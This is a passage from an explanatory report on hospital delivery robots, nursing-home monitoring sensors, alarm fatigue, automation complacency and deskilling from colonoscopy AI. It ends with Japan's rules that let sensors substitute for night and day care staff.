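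For each request, a dispatching program chooses between a transporter and a robot. A transporter collects the item, walks and hands it over. A robot travels more slowly and needs one worker to load it and another to receive the item. After carrying specimens or instruments it also needs cleaning. The program forecasts what would happen to all the waiting requests under each option and chooses the one with the lowest total for

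sum over all requests of w × max(0, C − d)

where C is the time at which the delivery would be complete and d is its deadline. The weight w is 4 for an urgent specimen and 1 for anything else. A specimen that arrives ten minutes late therefore adds 40 to the total, and an early delivery adds nothing.

Siwek and Świetlicka compared several versions of the program. The support-aware rule's forecast includes the time workers will spend helping the robots. As a control, another rule sent out about the same number of robots at random.

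Under the support-aware rule, 46% of robot missions began when no transporter was idle, compared with 18% under random admission. (These figures exclude an arrangement in which workers stationed at each location gave all the help.) This is because a robot seems most useful when many requests are waiting, which is also when every transporter is busy. The robot then needs help from those same people, and its calls waited an average of 6.3 minutes for a worker, compared with 4.9 minutes for the randomly timed robots.

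Siwek and Świetlicka then allowed a robot to leave only if there were idle workers to load it and to receive the item. This cut calls to staff from 6.5 to 3.6 a day and the time robots spent waiting for people from about 36 minutes a day to 16. Deliveries were also less late on average. Most of the improvement came from sending fewer robots, 1.4 a day instead of 2.6. Average lateness was lowest when people carried everything, although the difference was measurable only where staff were unavailable 80% of the time.

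Saving staff time did not always free staff for other work. When transporters provided all the help, the support-aware rule saved 4.7 minutes of staff time a day, but deliveries and robots displaced as much of the transporters' other work as before. A version of the rule that ignored the robots' need for help saved 30.9 minutes a day but displaced 11.2 more minutes of that other work. A manager who looked only at the minutes saved would consider this version a success and miss the displaced work.

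*A State Based Dispatch Controller for Hospital Delivery Robots* (Siwek and Świetlicka, 2026), a companion simulation, counted only idle periods of at least ten minutes, long enough for a worker to do something else properly. Per 100 beds, two robots reduced this idle time by 11.5 minutes each day and took up 56.4 minutes of staff support.

The November simulation also tested a staff shortage, the most common reason hospitals buy robots. With 44 transporters instead of 62, deliveries were later under every arrangement, and the disadvantage of using robots more than doubled.

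One remedy was to let the robot leave its load in a container at the destination, so that nobody had to receive it. This halved the robots' disadvantage. But it would also remove the person who might notice that the robot had brought the wrong medicine, so a hospital would need to check for that at another point.

These results depend on assumptions about one hospital. The simulated workers answer every call and lose only the minutes it takes. Real staff can ignore a waiting robot, and an interruption can cause them to make a mistake in whatever they were doing. The simulation covers physical help but not judgement, so it cannot show whether staff become less careful. It does show that software designed only for punctual deliveries can direct nearly half its robots to people who have no time for them.

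### Japanese homes with robots have more staff

By contrast, *Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes* (Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston, 2024; published in *Labour Economics* in 2025) found that Japanese nursing homes with robots employed more people and kept them longer. Residents had fewer pressure ulcers, and staff restrained them less often. As robots took over some tasks, care workers put more of their effort into work that requires human touch.

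The study surveyed the same homes in 2020 and 2022 about which robots they used and who or what performed each task. Japan's official definition of "care robot" includes monitoring systems, which had the strongest link with employment. ITIF's *Robot Adoption in Nursing Homes Is Positively Correlated with Productivity* (2024), a summary by a technology policy think tank, reports 26% fewer pressure ulcers and 7% fewer night-time falls among residents.

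The figure for pressure ulcers is important because preventing them requires a worker to go to the bed and move the person. These wounds develop when people who cannot leave their beds stay in one position for too long. If staff in homes with robots had generally watched screens instead of going to residents, one would expect more ulcers. Less use of restraints also makes sense if a sensor can warn staff that someone is getting up. However, Lee and colleagues report in a research brief that robots that help residents move around were associated with more falls.

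The study cannot establish that robots caused any of these differences. A good manager might be the reason a home buys robots, keeps its staff and turns its residents on time. Lee and colleagues accounted for size, management practices and location, but managers differ in ways that a survey does not capture. The coronavirus pandemic also fell between the two surveys and disrupted staffing everywhere.

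In *Robots and labor in the service sector*, Eggleston, Iizuka and colleagues (2026) tried to better isolate the causal effects of robots, using 2017 data on 857 Japanese nursing homes. About 26% of the homes had robots, most commonly monitoring systems. The homes with robots were larger, and 59% of them were raising wages to keep staff, compared with 45% of the others. Directly comparing homes with and without robots would therefore mix the effects of the robots with those of having more money or better management.

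To avoid this, Eggleston and colleagues used differences in public subsidies as an instrumental variable. Japan's prefectures, or regional governments, differed in how many robots they planned to subsidise per nursing home. The subsidies strongly predicted which homes bought robots, but the prefectures that offered them had similar labour markets to those that did not. If the subsidies affected staffing only by encouraging homes to buy robots, the staffing differences associated with the subsidies can be attributed to the robots.

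By this method, robots increased the number of care workers by about 28% and the number of nurses by about 39%. They also made homes about 26 percentage points less likely to report trouble keeping staff. In the direct comparison, homes with robots had only about 4% more care workers and 7% more nurses. Eggleston and colleagues suggest that homes which struggled to recruit were more likely to buy robots, which would hide part of the benefit. This is plausible, but the gap is so large that the higher estimates depend heavily on the assumption about subsidies. Prefectures paid the subsidies from a fund that also supported other improvements in care. The study accounted for subsidies for recruitment and buildings, but some other local policy could still have affected both robots and staffing.

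These results are good evidence that homes don't usually buy robots to lay off staff. They are weaker evidence about homes that are severely short of staff, because the homes in the 2017 data averaged between 1.2 and 1.5 residents for each nurse or care worker on the payroll, while the legal maximum was three. They don't show how supervision fares in a home that operates at the minimum staffing level, or under rules that permit fewer staff where there is technology.

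Neither study measured in-person checks or how long staff took to answer alerts, but Eggleston and colleagues cite a Japanese government survey in which 32% of workers who had used monitoring robots said the robots reduced visits to residents' rooms. Some of those visits probably only woke residents. Others may have been the only chance for someone to notice that a resident was feverish or frightened, and the survey doesn't distinguish between the two.

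### More people, but perhaps not more hours

All the additional staff in the 2017 data were non-regular employees, who have temporary or part-time contracts and fewer benefits. The number of regular employees did not change significantly. In the 2020 and 2022 surveys, the link between robots and employment was also strongest for non-regular care workers. ITIF reports a 3% fall in full-time care workers.

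Eggleston and colleagues had no data on hours worked, so we can't tell from the Japanese headcount figures whether total staff time increased. They acknowledge that homes may have replaced one full-time worker with two or more part-time ones. In the invented home above, replacing one of the two night workers with two people who each work 300 minutes would raise the number of staff from two to three without adding any staff time. Adding a worker for four hours would also raise the number to three, but it would increase the leftover time from 120 minutes to 360.

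Part-time staff could strengthen supervision if the home brings them in for the busiest hours. They may be less tired, and quicker to question a fault that regular staff have grown used to. Robots also help supervision if they make the job bearable enough for experienced workers to stay, because long-serving staff know what is normal for each resident.

But a person who works two evenings a week takes much longer to learn how a system behaves. In the Swedish nursing home, for instance, staff had to know the blind spots and likely false alarms in each apartment. Some of this knowledge can be lost at each additional handover. Workers who are new to care as well as to the home may also not recognise that a resident looks unwell when the screen shows nothing unusual. They are more likely to miss training held on their days off, and may feel less able to tell a manager that an expensive system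 is wrong.

A home can deal with much of this by paying part-time staff to attend training and by making one experienced person on each shift responsible for the system. But that person needs time for the job, and when a night shift is short-staffed, they are likely to be called away from it to help a resident off the floor.

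## Why do people check less when a system usually works?

Four processes could explain why a worker would check less even on a quiet night, when she has time to spare.

One reason is habituation. A worker who hears the same chime dozens of times a night may stop noticing it, whether or not she thinks the alerts are accurate. Another reason is rational discounting, in which she notices the chime but has learned that it seldom means anything, so she finishes what she is doing before she looks.

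Automation complacency mostly affects what people do when the system shows no alerts. If the phone has usually been right, the worker assumes that everyone is safe and stays in the office. Loss of skill makes the checks themselves worse. Someone who has relied on a system for years may go to the bedside and fail to see what is wrong.

| Process | What would point to it |
|---|---|
| Habituation | Responses recover when the sound changes, although the alerts are no more accurate |
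| Rational discounting | Responses improve once staff learn that false alerts have become rarer |
| Automation complacency | Staff overlook events that the system also missed |
| Loss of skill | Staff do worse without the system than they did before it arrived |

Alarm fatigue occurs when people who receive many alerts that need no action respond more slowly or not at all. Both habituation and discounting can cause it, but *Coping strategies of intensive care units nurses in alarm management* defines it in terms of desensitisation, which suggests habituation alone. The cause matters because a new sound might help a worker who no longer notices the old one, but would not help one who correctly believes that most alerts are false.

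One system can cause all four, because a detector can catch nearly every dangerous event even though nearly all of its alerts are false alarms.

### One real alert in 106

In another invented care home, with 40 residents, a dangerous event such as a fall happens 0.2 times a night on average. This rate is roughly realistic, since *Robots in Nursing Homes* gives an average of 1.7 falls per nursing home resident a year, or about 0.19 a day among 40 people. The home's detector catches 95% of dangerous events and sends 20 false alerts a night.

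Real alerts per night: 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.19

All alerts per night: 0.19 + 20 = 20.19

Proportion of alerts that are real: 0.19 ÷ 20.19 = 0.0094, or about one in 106

This detector misses only one dangerous event every 100 nights, which is good by one standard. But real danger is so rare that even a modest number of false alerts, here 20 for 40 people, far outnumbers the real ones.

| False alerts per night | Proportion of alerts that are real |
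|---|---|
| 20 | 1 in 106 |
| 10 | 1 in 54 |
| 5 | 1 in 27 |
| 1 | 1 in 6 |

Halving the false alerts nearly doubles the chance that an alert is real. The worker would welcome ten fewer interruptions, but about 53 of every 54 alerts would still be false, so she might not notice that they had become more reliable. For half of all alerts to be real, the detector could send only about one false alert every five nights.

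*Humans and Automation* identifies false alarms as a common reason people neglect an automated system. It adds that false alarms are often a problem because nobody considered how rare the dangerous event is when trading false alarms against missed events. That trade-off is hard to avoid. Suppose the home halves its false alerts by making the detector less sensitive, so that it catches 80% of dangerous events instead of 95%. If staff used to answer 80% of alerts, they would now have to answer 95% to reach as many people in danger.

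Ignoring alerts can look reasonable to each worker. Suppose ten people share the night shifts equally. Each receives about 737 alerts a year, of which seven are real. A worker who ignores a tenth of her alerts at random will ignore about 74, and has a roughly even chance of responding to all seven real ones. If all ten workers do the same, about seven dangerous events a year go unanswered. A worker who ignores a real alert may never find out, because a colleague may find the resident on the next round.

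In practice, workers decide which alerts to ignore by what they know about the residents, such as who sets off the alarm by sitting up to scratch her back and who fell last week. This is safer than ignoring alerts at random, but it gives little protection to a resident who has never fallen before.

At four minutes per alert, staff spend about seven hours answering alerts for each real event. A home might well consider finding someone with a broken hip worth that time. But a worker may have to leave a resident who is in pain to answer an alert that has less than a 1% chance of being real. Staying with him is often the right decision, but workers who routinely ignore alerts for this reason will eventually fail to help someone who has fallen.

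False alerts also have a small benefit, because a worker who answers one in person sees a resident she might not otherwise have visited. A home that halves its false alerts and changes nothing else could therefore end up with fewer in-person checks.

### How staff respond to alerts in nursing homes and hospitals

*Validation of accuracy of SVM-based fall detection system* tested a wearable fall detector on recordings from nine residents of a care facility. In 214 hours, the detector caught the only fall and produced ten false alarms. At that rate, it would produce about 19 false alarms in a ten-hour night with 40 residents, which is close to the example of 20 false alerts a night. The number might be lower when residents are asleep.

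One in 11 of those alarms was real, a much higher share than the one in 106, but this figure depends on a single fall. At the average of 1.7 falls per resident a year, one would expect only about 0.04 falls in 214 hours. With that average and the same rate of false alarms, about one alarm in 240 would be real.

Other studies report much lower rates of false alarms, partly because they use a looser standard for a correct alert. *The Effectiveness of a Wireless Modular Bed Absence Sensor Device* tested a sensor that warned hospital nurses when older patients left their beds. The sensor detected every exit, and only 32% of its alarms were a nuisance. There were about 0.3 alarms per patient a day, or 12 a day among 40 patients. An alarm counts as correct if the patient has left the bed, even if the nurse arrives to find them walking steadily to the toilet. After enough of these visits, the nurse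 may start to discount alarms even when they are correct.

The definition matters even more in intensive care, where published figures seem to contradict each other. *Coping strategies of intensive care units nurses in alarm management* cites a study in which patients had 950 to 987 alarms a day, about 15% of them false. *Improving the Safety, Effectiveness, and Efficiency of Clinical Alarm Systems* cites 150 to 400 alarms per patient a day and says that between 86% and 99.5% of alarms from patient monitors are false. Differences in equipment and counting could explain part of the gap. Researchers probably also disagree about whether to count an alarm as false when it accurately detects a brief drop in oxygen that corrects itself within seconds. Either way, the nurse has nothing to do when she arrives. *Alarm-Related Workload in Default and Modified Alarm Settings* cites an estimate that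 about 70% of alarms in adult intensive care add nothing to nurses' work.

Staff leave many alerts waiting. *Use of Notification and Communication Technology (Call Light Systems) in Nursing Homes*, an observational study, found that nursing assistants answered most call-light alarms, although managers expected all staff to respond. About half the time, the assistants took more than five minutes, longer than managers considered acceptable. In 15 of 201 instances, residents had left their bed or chair to ask for help at the door. The study attributes some of the delay to assistants' low opinion of the call lights, which residents often used for things that were not urgent. Staff can therefore discount a resident's deliberate call as well as an alert from an unreliable sensor.

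Nurses at four American hospitals reported shorter times in *Perspectives of staff nurses*, a survey about call lights, averaging 3.4 to 3.7 minutes to answer a call, depending on the shift. Slightly less than half thought that call lights mattered to patient safety, and about half thought that answering them interfered with critical parts of their job. The two studies covered different workplaces, so the gap between five minutes and three and a half does not prove that the nurses underestimated their response times. But people cannot account for lights they never noticed when they estimate how quickly they respond.

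*Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management* measured how intensive care nurses responded to alarms before and after they began using a manual on handling them. A response counted as effective if the nurse checked the alarm, interpreted it and then dealt with the cause or told a doctor. It counted as ineffective if the nurse silenced the alarm without investigating, answered late or ignored it. Effective responses rose from 38.9% to 46.9%. This suggests that poor responses were partly a matter of judgement or routine, which instruction can change, though more than half of the responses were still ineffective.

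The evidence for habituation itself is weaker. *Alarming and/or Alerting Device Effectiveness in Reducing Falls in Long-Term Care*, a review of bed and chair alarms in care homes, identified a recurring theme of staff growing so used to the sounds that they no longer recognised them or paid attention. The review counted how often the literature mentioned such problems, but did not measure how quickly staff responded. The most common barrier, with 23 of 61 mentions, was that alarms do not work as the only measure against falls.

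Falls are a poor measure of staff attention. *The Effectiveness of a Wireless Modular Bed Absence Sensor Device* describes a randomised trial in which hospital units that used more bed alarms had no significant reduction in falls. *Digital Healthcare Approaches for Fall Detection and Prediction in Older Adults*, a 2025 review, also found no consistent reduction, and some units recorded more falls, probably because they missed fewer of them. Staff may have ignored the alarms, but an unsteady person can also fall before an attentive nurse reaches the room.

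Noise may also weaken responses by harming the people who have to respond. *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses*, a review of 13 studies by Bråberg, Vesterlund and colleagues, found harmful effects on nurses' bodies, mental well-being and work, as well as risks to patients. A nurse with a headache may be slow to answer an alarm even if she hears it clearly and takes it seriously.

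These studies are good evidence that alarm fatigue exists in nursing homes and hospitals. They are weaker evidence that responses worsen over time, because they don't follow the same workers from the day the alarms were installed. A nursing assistant who takes six minutes to answer a light may have taken six minutes from the beginning. The studies also can't distinguish workers who no longer notice an alert from those who notice it and decide to wait. A nursing home could test this by comparing responses to accurate and inaccurate sensors that make the same sound. If staff could tell which sensor had sent each alert, faster responses to the accurate sensors would indicate that staff notice the alerts but give less weight to those from the inaccurate ones.

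### When the system is quiet

Automation complacency is harder to observe than alarm fatigue because logs record unanswered alerts but not checks that nobody thought to make. Most of the theory about it comes from factories and aircraft.

In *Ironies of Automation*, a short paper on industrial control rooms, Bainbridge (1983) pointed out that designers automate a job because they consider people unreliable, then leave people to do whatever the designers could not automate. This usually means watching the machine and taking over when it fails. Bainbridge argued that people are badly suited to watching. Earlier research had shown that even highly motivated people cannot keep watching something for more than about half an hour if almost nothing happens. The usual solution is an automatic alarm, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm stops working, and people don't watch an alarm closely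 if it has worked acceptably for a long time.

Asking operators to keep a log doesn't guarantee attention, because they "can write down numbers without noticing what they are". The same could happen when a care worker ticks off a list of sensors at the start of each shift.

Bainbridge also warned that an automatic controller can hide a developing fault by compensating for it until the process is beyond control. She therefore wanted automatic systems to fail obviously. Staff noticed when the care robots stalled in corridors, but they may not notice when a monitoring system has lost its connection.

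Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) tested complacency in a laboratory. Volunteers used a simple flight simulation for several half-hour sessions, steering and managing fuel by hand while an automatic routine checked for engine faults. They also had to catch any faults the routine missed. The routine was equally reliable throughout for some volunteers, while for others it alternated between high and low reliability every ten minutes.

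After about 20 minutes, volunteers whose routine had constant reliability were much worse at catching the faults it missed than those whose routine varied in reliability. The changes in reliability seem to have kept the second group alert. But when monitoring was their only task, volunteers caught missed faults very efficiently, and it made no difference whether reliability was constant.

This last result complicates Bainbridge's claim that people cannot monitor, but does not refute it, because the faults in the simulation came every few minutes, whereas a care worker may wait weeks for a detector to miss a fall. The result does suggest that competing work is an important part of the problem, since a worker who divides her attention between a screen and other tasks learns that the screen needs it least.

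Parasuraman and Manzey developed this explanation in their review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010). They concluded that complacency appears when manual tasks compete with an automated one for attention, affects experts as well as beginners, and does not disappear with simple practice. Researchers had usually treated complacency separately from automation bias, the tendency to follow a system's wrong advice or to do nothing because it gave no warning. The review found that the two overlap and that both depend centrally on attention. Complacency therefore seems less like laziness or carelessness, and managers have little reason to expect that telling staff to be more vigilant will solve it.

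It is hard to say how much checking would be enough. In the invented home, the detector misses one dangerous event every 100 nights. If staff looked into all 40 rooms three times a night, they would make 12,000 visits for each missed event. If missed falls were the only concern, it would be sensible for a worker to cut back on her rounds.

This reasoning assumes that the detector is working, but a worker may have left the alarm off after her last visit, as could happen in the Swedish nursing home. It also overlooks the thirst, pain, fever and fear that staff can find on rounds and that a fall detector isn't designed to detect. Staff can't infer from a low rate of missed falls how often they would find these problems.

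*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less when AI was helping them look for growths in the bowel. In another experiment, people reading breast scans found fewer signs of cancer when they expected help from a computer. Both results suggest that people search less thoroughly when they think something else is searching too.

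The idea that care home staff become complacent is still an inference from such experiments. It is plausible because night staff nearly always have competing tasks and a monitoring system may behave the same way for months. But unlike the volunteers who monitored an engine in a flight simulation, care workers can have relationships with the residents they look after. A care worker may look in on a resident because she likes him or promised his daughter she would, and she might keep doing so even if the sensor is reliable.

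### Can people lose the skill to check?

Regular checks only help if the overseer can recognise a problem and knows what to do about it. Bainbridge observed that physical skills deteriorate without use, so an experienced operator who has spent years watching a machine may have lost the skill to run it. That operator usually has to take over because something unusual has made the machine fail, which is when skill matters most.

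People also forget knowledge they rarely use. They learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the results. Bainbridge worried that the first automated plants worked well because their operators had run them by hand, and that later generations would lack this experience. The same could happen in a care home. Workers who spent years visiting residents at night can guess a good deal from a grey image on a phone, because they know how each resident looks when unwell. Workers who join after the sensors arrive may never learn this.

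Skills can disappear over long periods. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* describes a 2018 study of accountants who had used an automated system for more than a decade. When they lost the system, they found they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. In care, the evidence is mostly workers' own reports, such as those of the Finnish staff who felt they were getting worse at identifying medicines.

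The best-known measurement in medicine comes from a study of colonoscopy by Budzyń and colleagues. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, looking for adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. A standard measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the percentage of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

At the end of 2021, four Polish clinics introduced an AI system that marks suspected growths on the screen during colonoscopies. It switched on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies from the three months before the system was introduced with those done on days without AI in the three months after. They left out the first 100 examinations at each clinic after the system arrived. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had been in practice for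 about 28 years on average.

| | Examinations | Found at least one adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| After AI arrived, on days without it | 648 | 22.4% |
| After AI arrived, on days with it | 734 | 25.3% |

The detection rate without AI fell by six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. They suggest that doctors who become used to AI are less motivated, focused and responsible when they have to work without it.

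This result has serious weaknesses, several of which Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge. The number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382 over a similar period, because Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022 and the clinics took more patients from their waiting lists. Busier doctors may have hurried, and the study had no data on how long they spent looking. The new patients may also have differed in ways the researchers could not adjust for. The clinics with the highest detection rates beforehand had the largest falls, which might mean only that unusually high rates were returning to normal.

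The last row of the table shows that doctors using AI had a detection rate of 25.3%, below the original 28.4%, although the difference was not statistically significant. This raises another doubt, because if the AI helped and the only other change was that doctors had become worse without it, detection with AI might be expected to exceed the original rate. Perhaps the doctors had become so passive that the AI could not make up for it, but a change in patients or workload could also have lowered detection both with and without the AI.

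It is also unclear whether the doctors had lost a skill. Three months is a short time to forget something practised for 28 years, especially when they were still doing it unaided on many days. They may have been searching less actively, which would be closer to complacency. That would be better news, since attention can recover faster than a skill. Detection of advanced adenomas barely changed, so the study also doesn't establish how much harm patients suffered.

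Critics and supporters disagree mainly about how to interpret the fall. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, warned in Science Media Centre España's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) that other factors might explain it. In a letter with the same title as the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) called the change "skill reallocation". They argued that when a tool reliably takes over part of a task, doctors practise that part less and attend more to others, such as examining areas that are hard to see. In their view, this becomes unsafe only if the hospital fails to preserve the skills people need when the tool is absent or wrong. Budzyń and two co-authors replied that their study was meant to generate hypotheses and that better trials should test them.

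Two other studies found no decline. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed one Japanese centre for three years, covering 4,712 colonoscopies by 53 doctors. The centre had AI in half of its examination rooms, and detection without AI did not fall. Doctors who were good at finding adenomas before the centre introduced AI kept improving, while the others stayed about the same. However, the study left out novices, and an accompanying editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, notes that the research team included developers of the AI system.

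Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, saw a different problem in the Japanese data. Doctors had found 31 invasive cancers without AI and only 16 with it, in groups of equal size. Henry and East suggest that the AI may draw attention to small, trivial growths and away from dangerous ones. Okumura and colleagues, in *Reply to Henry and East*, answer that the numbers were small and that the cancers averaged about two centimetres across, too large for AI to make much difference to whether a doctor sees them. They think it more likely that the two groups of patients differed. If Henry and East are right, the AI weakened doctors' attention while it was switched on, without reducing their skill.

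The most direct test is a Norwegian study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026). It followed the same 13 doctors before they had AI, while they used it and after they stopped using it. Across 5,013 colonoscopies, it measured how often the doctors found at least one growth of five millimetres or more.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
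|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while they used it. After adjustment, neither group was significantly better or worse afterwards than before.

The Norwegian study has a stronger design than the Polish one because it followed each doctor through all three stages. However, three of the less experienced doctors performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last stage, and that group was also gaining experience during the study, which could have hidden a decline. For the experienced doctors, the estimate is uncertain enough to allow a modest decline. A fall of about a fifth in the odds of finding a growth would be compatible with both studies' results, although they counted different kinds of growth.

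Together, the three studies make a large and universal loss of skill within months unlikely. They do not rule out smaller losses, losses over many years, or trainees never acquiring the skill. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both the Polish and the Norwegian studies, said in a June 2026 article, reprinted in Scientific American, that more research was needed to confirm the effect.

Even a real loss of skill might be acceptable if people and AI do better together. GI & Hepatology News' *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds* reports that the adenoma detection rate rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at 42 American veterans' facilities that received AI and fell slightly at 97 that did not. By this measure, patients at the facilities with AI were better off, whether or not their doctors would have done worse alone. The study did not test the doctors without AI, and its first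 author, Jason Dominitz, regards loss of skill as an open question.

This defence works less well for an overseer, who has to notice when the system is wrong. A colonoscopist using AI still looks at the whole bowel and can find a growth the AI missed, but a care worker who sees residents mainly after an alert has fewer chances to catch a mistake and less practice at recognising one. She also needs different skills, such as noticing that a man who normally complains about his breakfast has gone quiet, and there is no standard detection rate that would show a manager she was getting worse at this.

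## Do funding, staffing rules and contracts reward less supervision?

A manager may have no figures showing that staff are checking residents less carefully, but she knows how much staff time the checks take. If the invented home with 40 residents drops one of its three nightly rounds, and each room check takes a minute and a half, staff save an hour a night, or 365 hours a year. That saving appears in the next rota. The home's detector misses about 3.7 dangerous events a year. If the three rounds were evenly spaced, the dropped round would have been the first to follow about a third of those events, so roughly one resident a year will wait some hours longer for help. The delay will look like bad luck, because the detector failed and nobody broke a rule.

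A care home's records may not show that supervision has weakened. Inspectors are rarely there at night, so they rely on what staff have signed, and the signature for a completed round looks the same whether the worker stood at each bedside or glanced at her phone.

Contracts can also allow supervision to weaken. If a supplier charges a monthly fee per sensor and guarantees that the sensors will be online 99% of the time, both sides can meet the contract while alerts go unanswered. If a care home has cut night shifts to pay for the sensors, it would need new money to restore night rounds.

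### How organisations drift

Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, described how this happens in *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997). In his model, people can vary how they work as long as the organisation stays solvent, the workload is bearable and the work is safe. Managers press for lower costs, and workers look for less tiring ways to do the job. Both pressures push the work towards the limit of what is safe, which is hard to see until somebody crosses it.

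In a care home, a manager might shorten the overlap between the evening and night shifts, a superuser might make the sensors less sensitive because staff complain about false alarms, and a night worker might stop visiting residents who appear to be asleep on her screen. Each change is reasonable if the other protections still work, and each person assumes that they do. Rasmussen pointed out that weakening one of several layers of defence usually has no visible effect. Staff may not discover that all three protections have been weakened until a resident falls.

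In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan studied why people stop noticing such changes. The book is a history of the American space shuttle that broke apart in 1986, killing seven people. Engineers had found damage to the booster rockets' seals after earlier flights, although the design allowed for none. Each time, they analysed the damage, judged the risk acceptable and saw the shuttle return safely from its next flight, and eventually some damage seemed normal. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance. She concluded that the people involved had mostly followed their organisation's procedures and had not knowingly gambled with lives.

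The equivalent in a care home might start with a rule that the night worker tests every sensor at the start of her shift. On a busy night she tests half, and nothing goes wrong. A few months later everyone tests half, and new colleagues learn the job that way. Eventually the manager changes the checklist to require only "a sample". An audit would then find no violation, because a worker who tests half the sensors is following the rules.

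Both accounts come from industries where accidents are dramatic and investigators reconstruct the decisions behind them in detail. This creates a risk of hindsight bias, because organisations also drop many checks that turn out to have been useless, and those cases are rarely written about. The accounts explain how supervision could erode, but not how often this happens in care.

### Japan's lower minimum for night staff

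Japan's national rules let care facilities substitute sensors for staff. Its politicians have long hoped that machines would make up for a shortage of care workers. Vogt and König (2021), in *Robotic devices and ICT in long-term care in Japan*, recall a governing-party legislator who insisted in 2006 that technology would prevent any such shortage. One of the four care facilities they visited in 2019 had shrunk to fewer than 20 residents because it could not find staff. Managers hoped the devices would make the job less exhausting and easier to recruit for, but staff were reluctant to use the robotic ones.

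Japan's government revises the fees and conditions of its long-term care insurance every three years. The 2021 revision lowered the minimum number of night workers for nursing homes with a traditional layout if they had sensors for every resident. The health ministry (厚生労働省) set out the figures in *Proposed Revisions to the Deliberation Report* (2023).

| Residents | Ordinary minimum at night | Minimum with sensors |
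|---|---|---|
| Up to 25 | 1 | 1 |
| 26 to 60 | 2 | 1.6 |
| 61 to 80 | 3 | 2.4 |
| 81 to 100 | 4 | 3.2 |

The fractions are averages over the night. A home with 40 residents could keep one worker on duty throughout and a second for 60% of the time. Homes with more than 60 residents must always have at least two workers present.

The fees also reward the change. Homes receive a bonus for employing more night staff than the minimum. According to the ministry's *Promoting Productivity in Care Settings and Larger-Scale Management* (September 2023), a home with sensors for a tenth of its residents qualifies with 0.9 workers above the minimum. A home that has sensors for everyone and uses the lower minimum qualifies with 0.8 workers above it. With 40 residents, the first home needs 2.9 night workers and the second 2.4, but both receive 22 units per resident per day. At about ten yen a unit, that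 is roughly 8,800 yen a day for each home.

*Points to Note on Night Staffing Standards When Introducing Technology* (2021), the ministry's notice to local authorities, sets demanding conditions. Every room must have a sensor that tells staff when someone is leaving the bed, and every night worker must have a headset or similar device. A committee that includes night staff must oversee a trial of at least three months, during which the home keeps its ordinary staffing. Staff must check the equipment for faults at a set time each day, and someone must be available to reach the home within about 30 minutes in an emergency. The home must also ask night workers about stress, breaks and overtime, and investigate any accidents or near misses the equipment causes.

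The notice also forbids homes to abolish scheduled rounds as a blanket policy. They must decide on rounds for each resident according to that person's condition. This directly guards against substitution, but the notice sets no minimum number of visits and does not require homes to count them. Local authorities check compliance by reading a summary of the committee's minutes, and can request more documents if they think it necessary.

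### Do sensors save as much time as the rule takes away?

The lower minimum removes 20% of night staff time. The ministry's trials provide a rough idea of how much work the sensors remove. *Verifying the Effects of Efforts to Improve Productivity through Technology* (April 2023) pools results from 111 facilities over three years and fits a curve to them:

minutes of direct care and rounds = 90.252x² − 123x + 279.15

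where x is the proportion of residents with a sensor. With no sensors (x = 0) the curve gives 279 minutes, and with sensors for everyone (x = 1) it gives 246, a fall of about 12%. The lowest point, 237 minutes, comes when about two thirds of residents have sensors. Perhaps the last third adds more alerts than it saves visits, although the dip could also be an accident of the fitted curve.

In the invented home, two night workers had 1,200 minutes between them, and planned care and alerts took up 1,080. Under the lower minimum they would have 960 minutes. If sensors cut planned care by 12%, from 1,000 minutes to 880, that care and the 80 minutes of alerts would fill the whole 960, leaving no time for breaks, paperwork or noticing that a sensor had slipped.

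A real home might do better, because headsets and electronic records also save time, and staff can move some tasks to the day shift. The rule also sets only a minimum, and many homes employ more people than it requires. But a home that cuts staffing to the minimum should not assume that the sensors have freed a fifth of its night staff's time.

The conditions also bind only the homes that claim the lower minimum or a related bonus. A home that keeps its ordinary staffing can install sensors and let rounds become less frequent without holding a trial. In the ministry's 2022 survey, 30% of facilities offering residential or overnight care had monitoring systems. Only 28% of the 1,153 facilities that answered the relevant question had a committee for the safe use of care technology, and 25% had trained staff in such technology during the past year. In *Promoting Productivity in Care Settings: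 Direction of the Revision* (November 2023), the ministry proposed making committees compulsory after a three-year transition.

### The 2024 rule for private care homes

The 2024 revision extended the exchange to daytime staffing. Private care homes that provide care themselves normally need at least one nurse or care worker for every three residents who need care. A home that uses sensors, headsets and electronic records, and reorganises its work, may now have 0.9 workers for every three residents, or one for every 3.33. Under *Relaxed Night Staffing Standards for Facilities with Monitoring Devices*, the revision also allowed geriatric health facilities to cut night staff from 2 workers to 1.6. Facilities that use such technology and report data on its effects can receive a new monthly bonus of 10 or 100 units per resident, described in *Promoting the Use of Care Robots, ICT and Other Technology*.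 Yokohama's *2026 Group Guidance for Private Care Homes*, a June 2026 briefing, still lists both the bonus and the lower staff ratio.

The evidence for the new ratio came from trials in 17 homes. Twelve belonged to one company, SOMPO Care, and the highest ratio among them was 3.30 residents per worker. The ministry then repeated the trial in the remaining five homes, run by three other companies.

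| Home | Residents per worker before | Residents per worker after |
|---|---|---|
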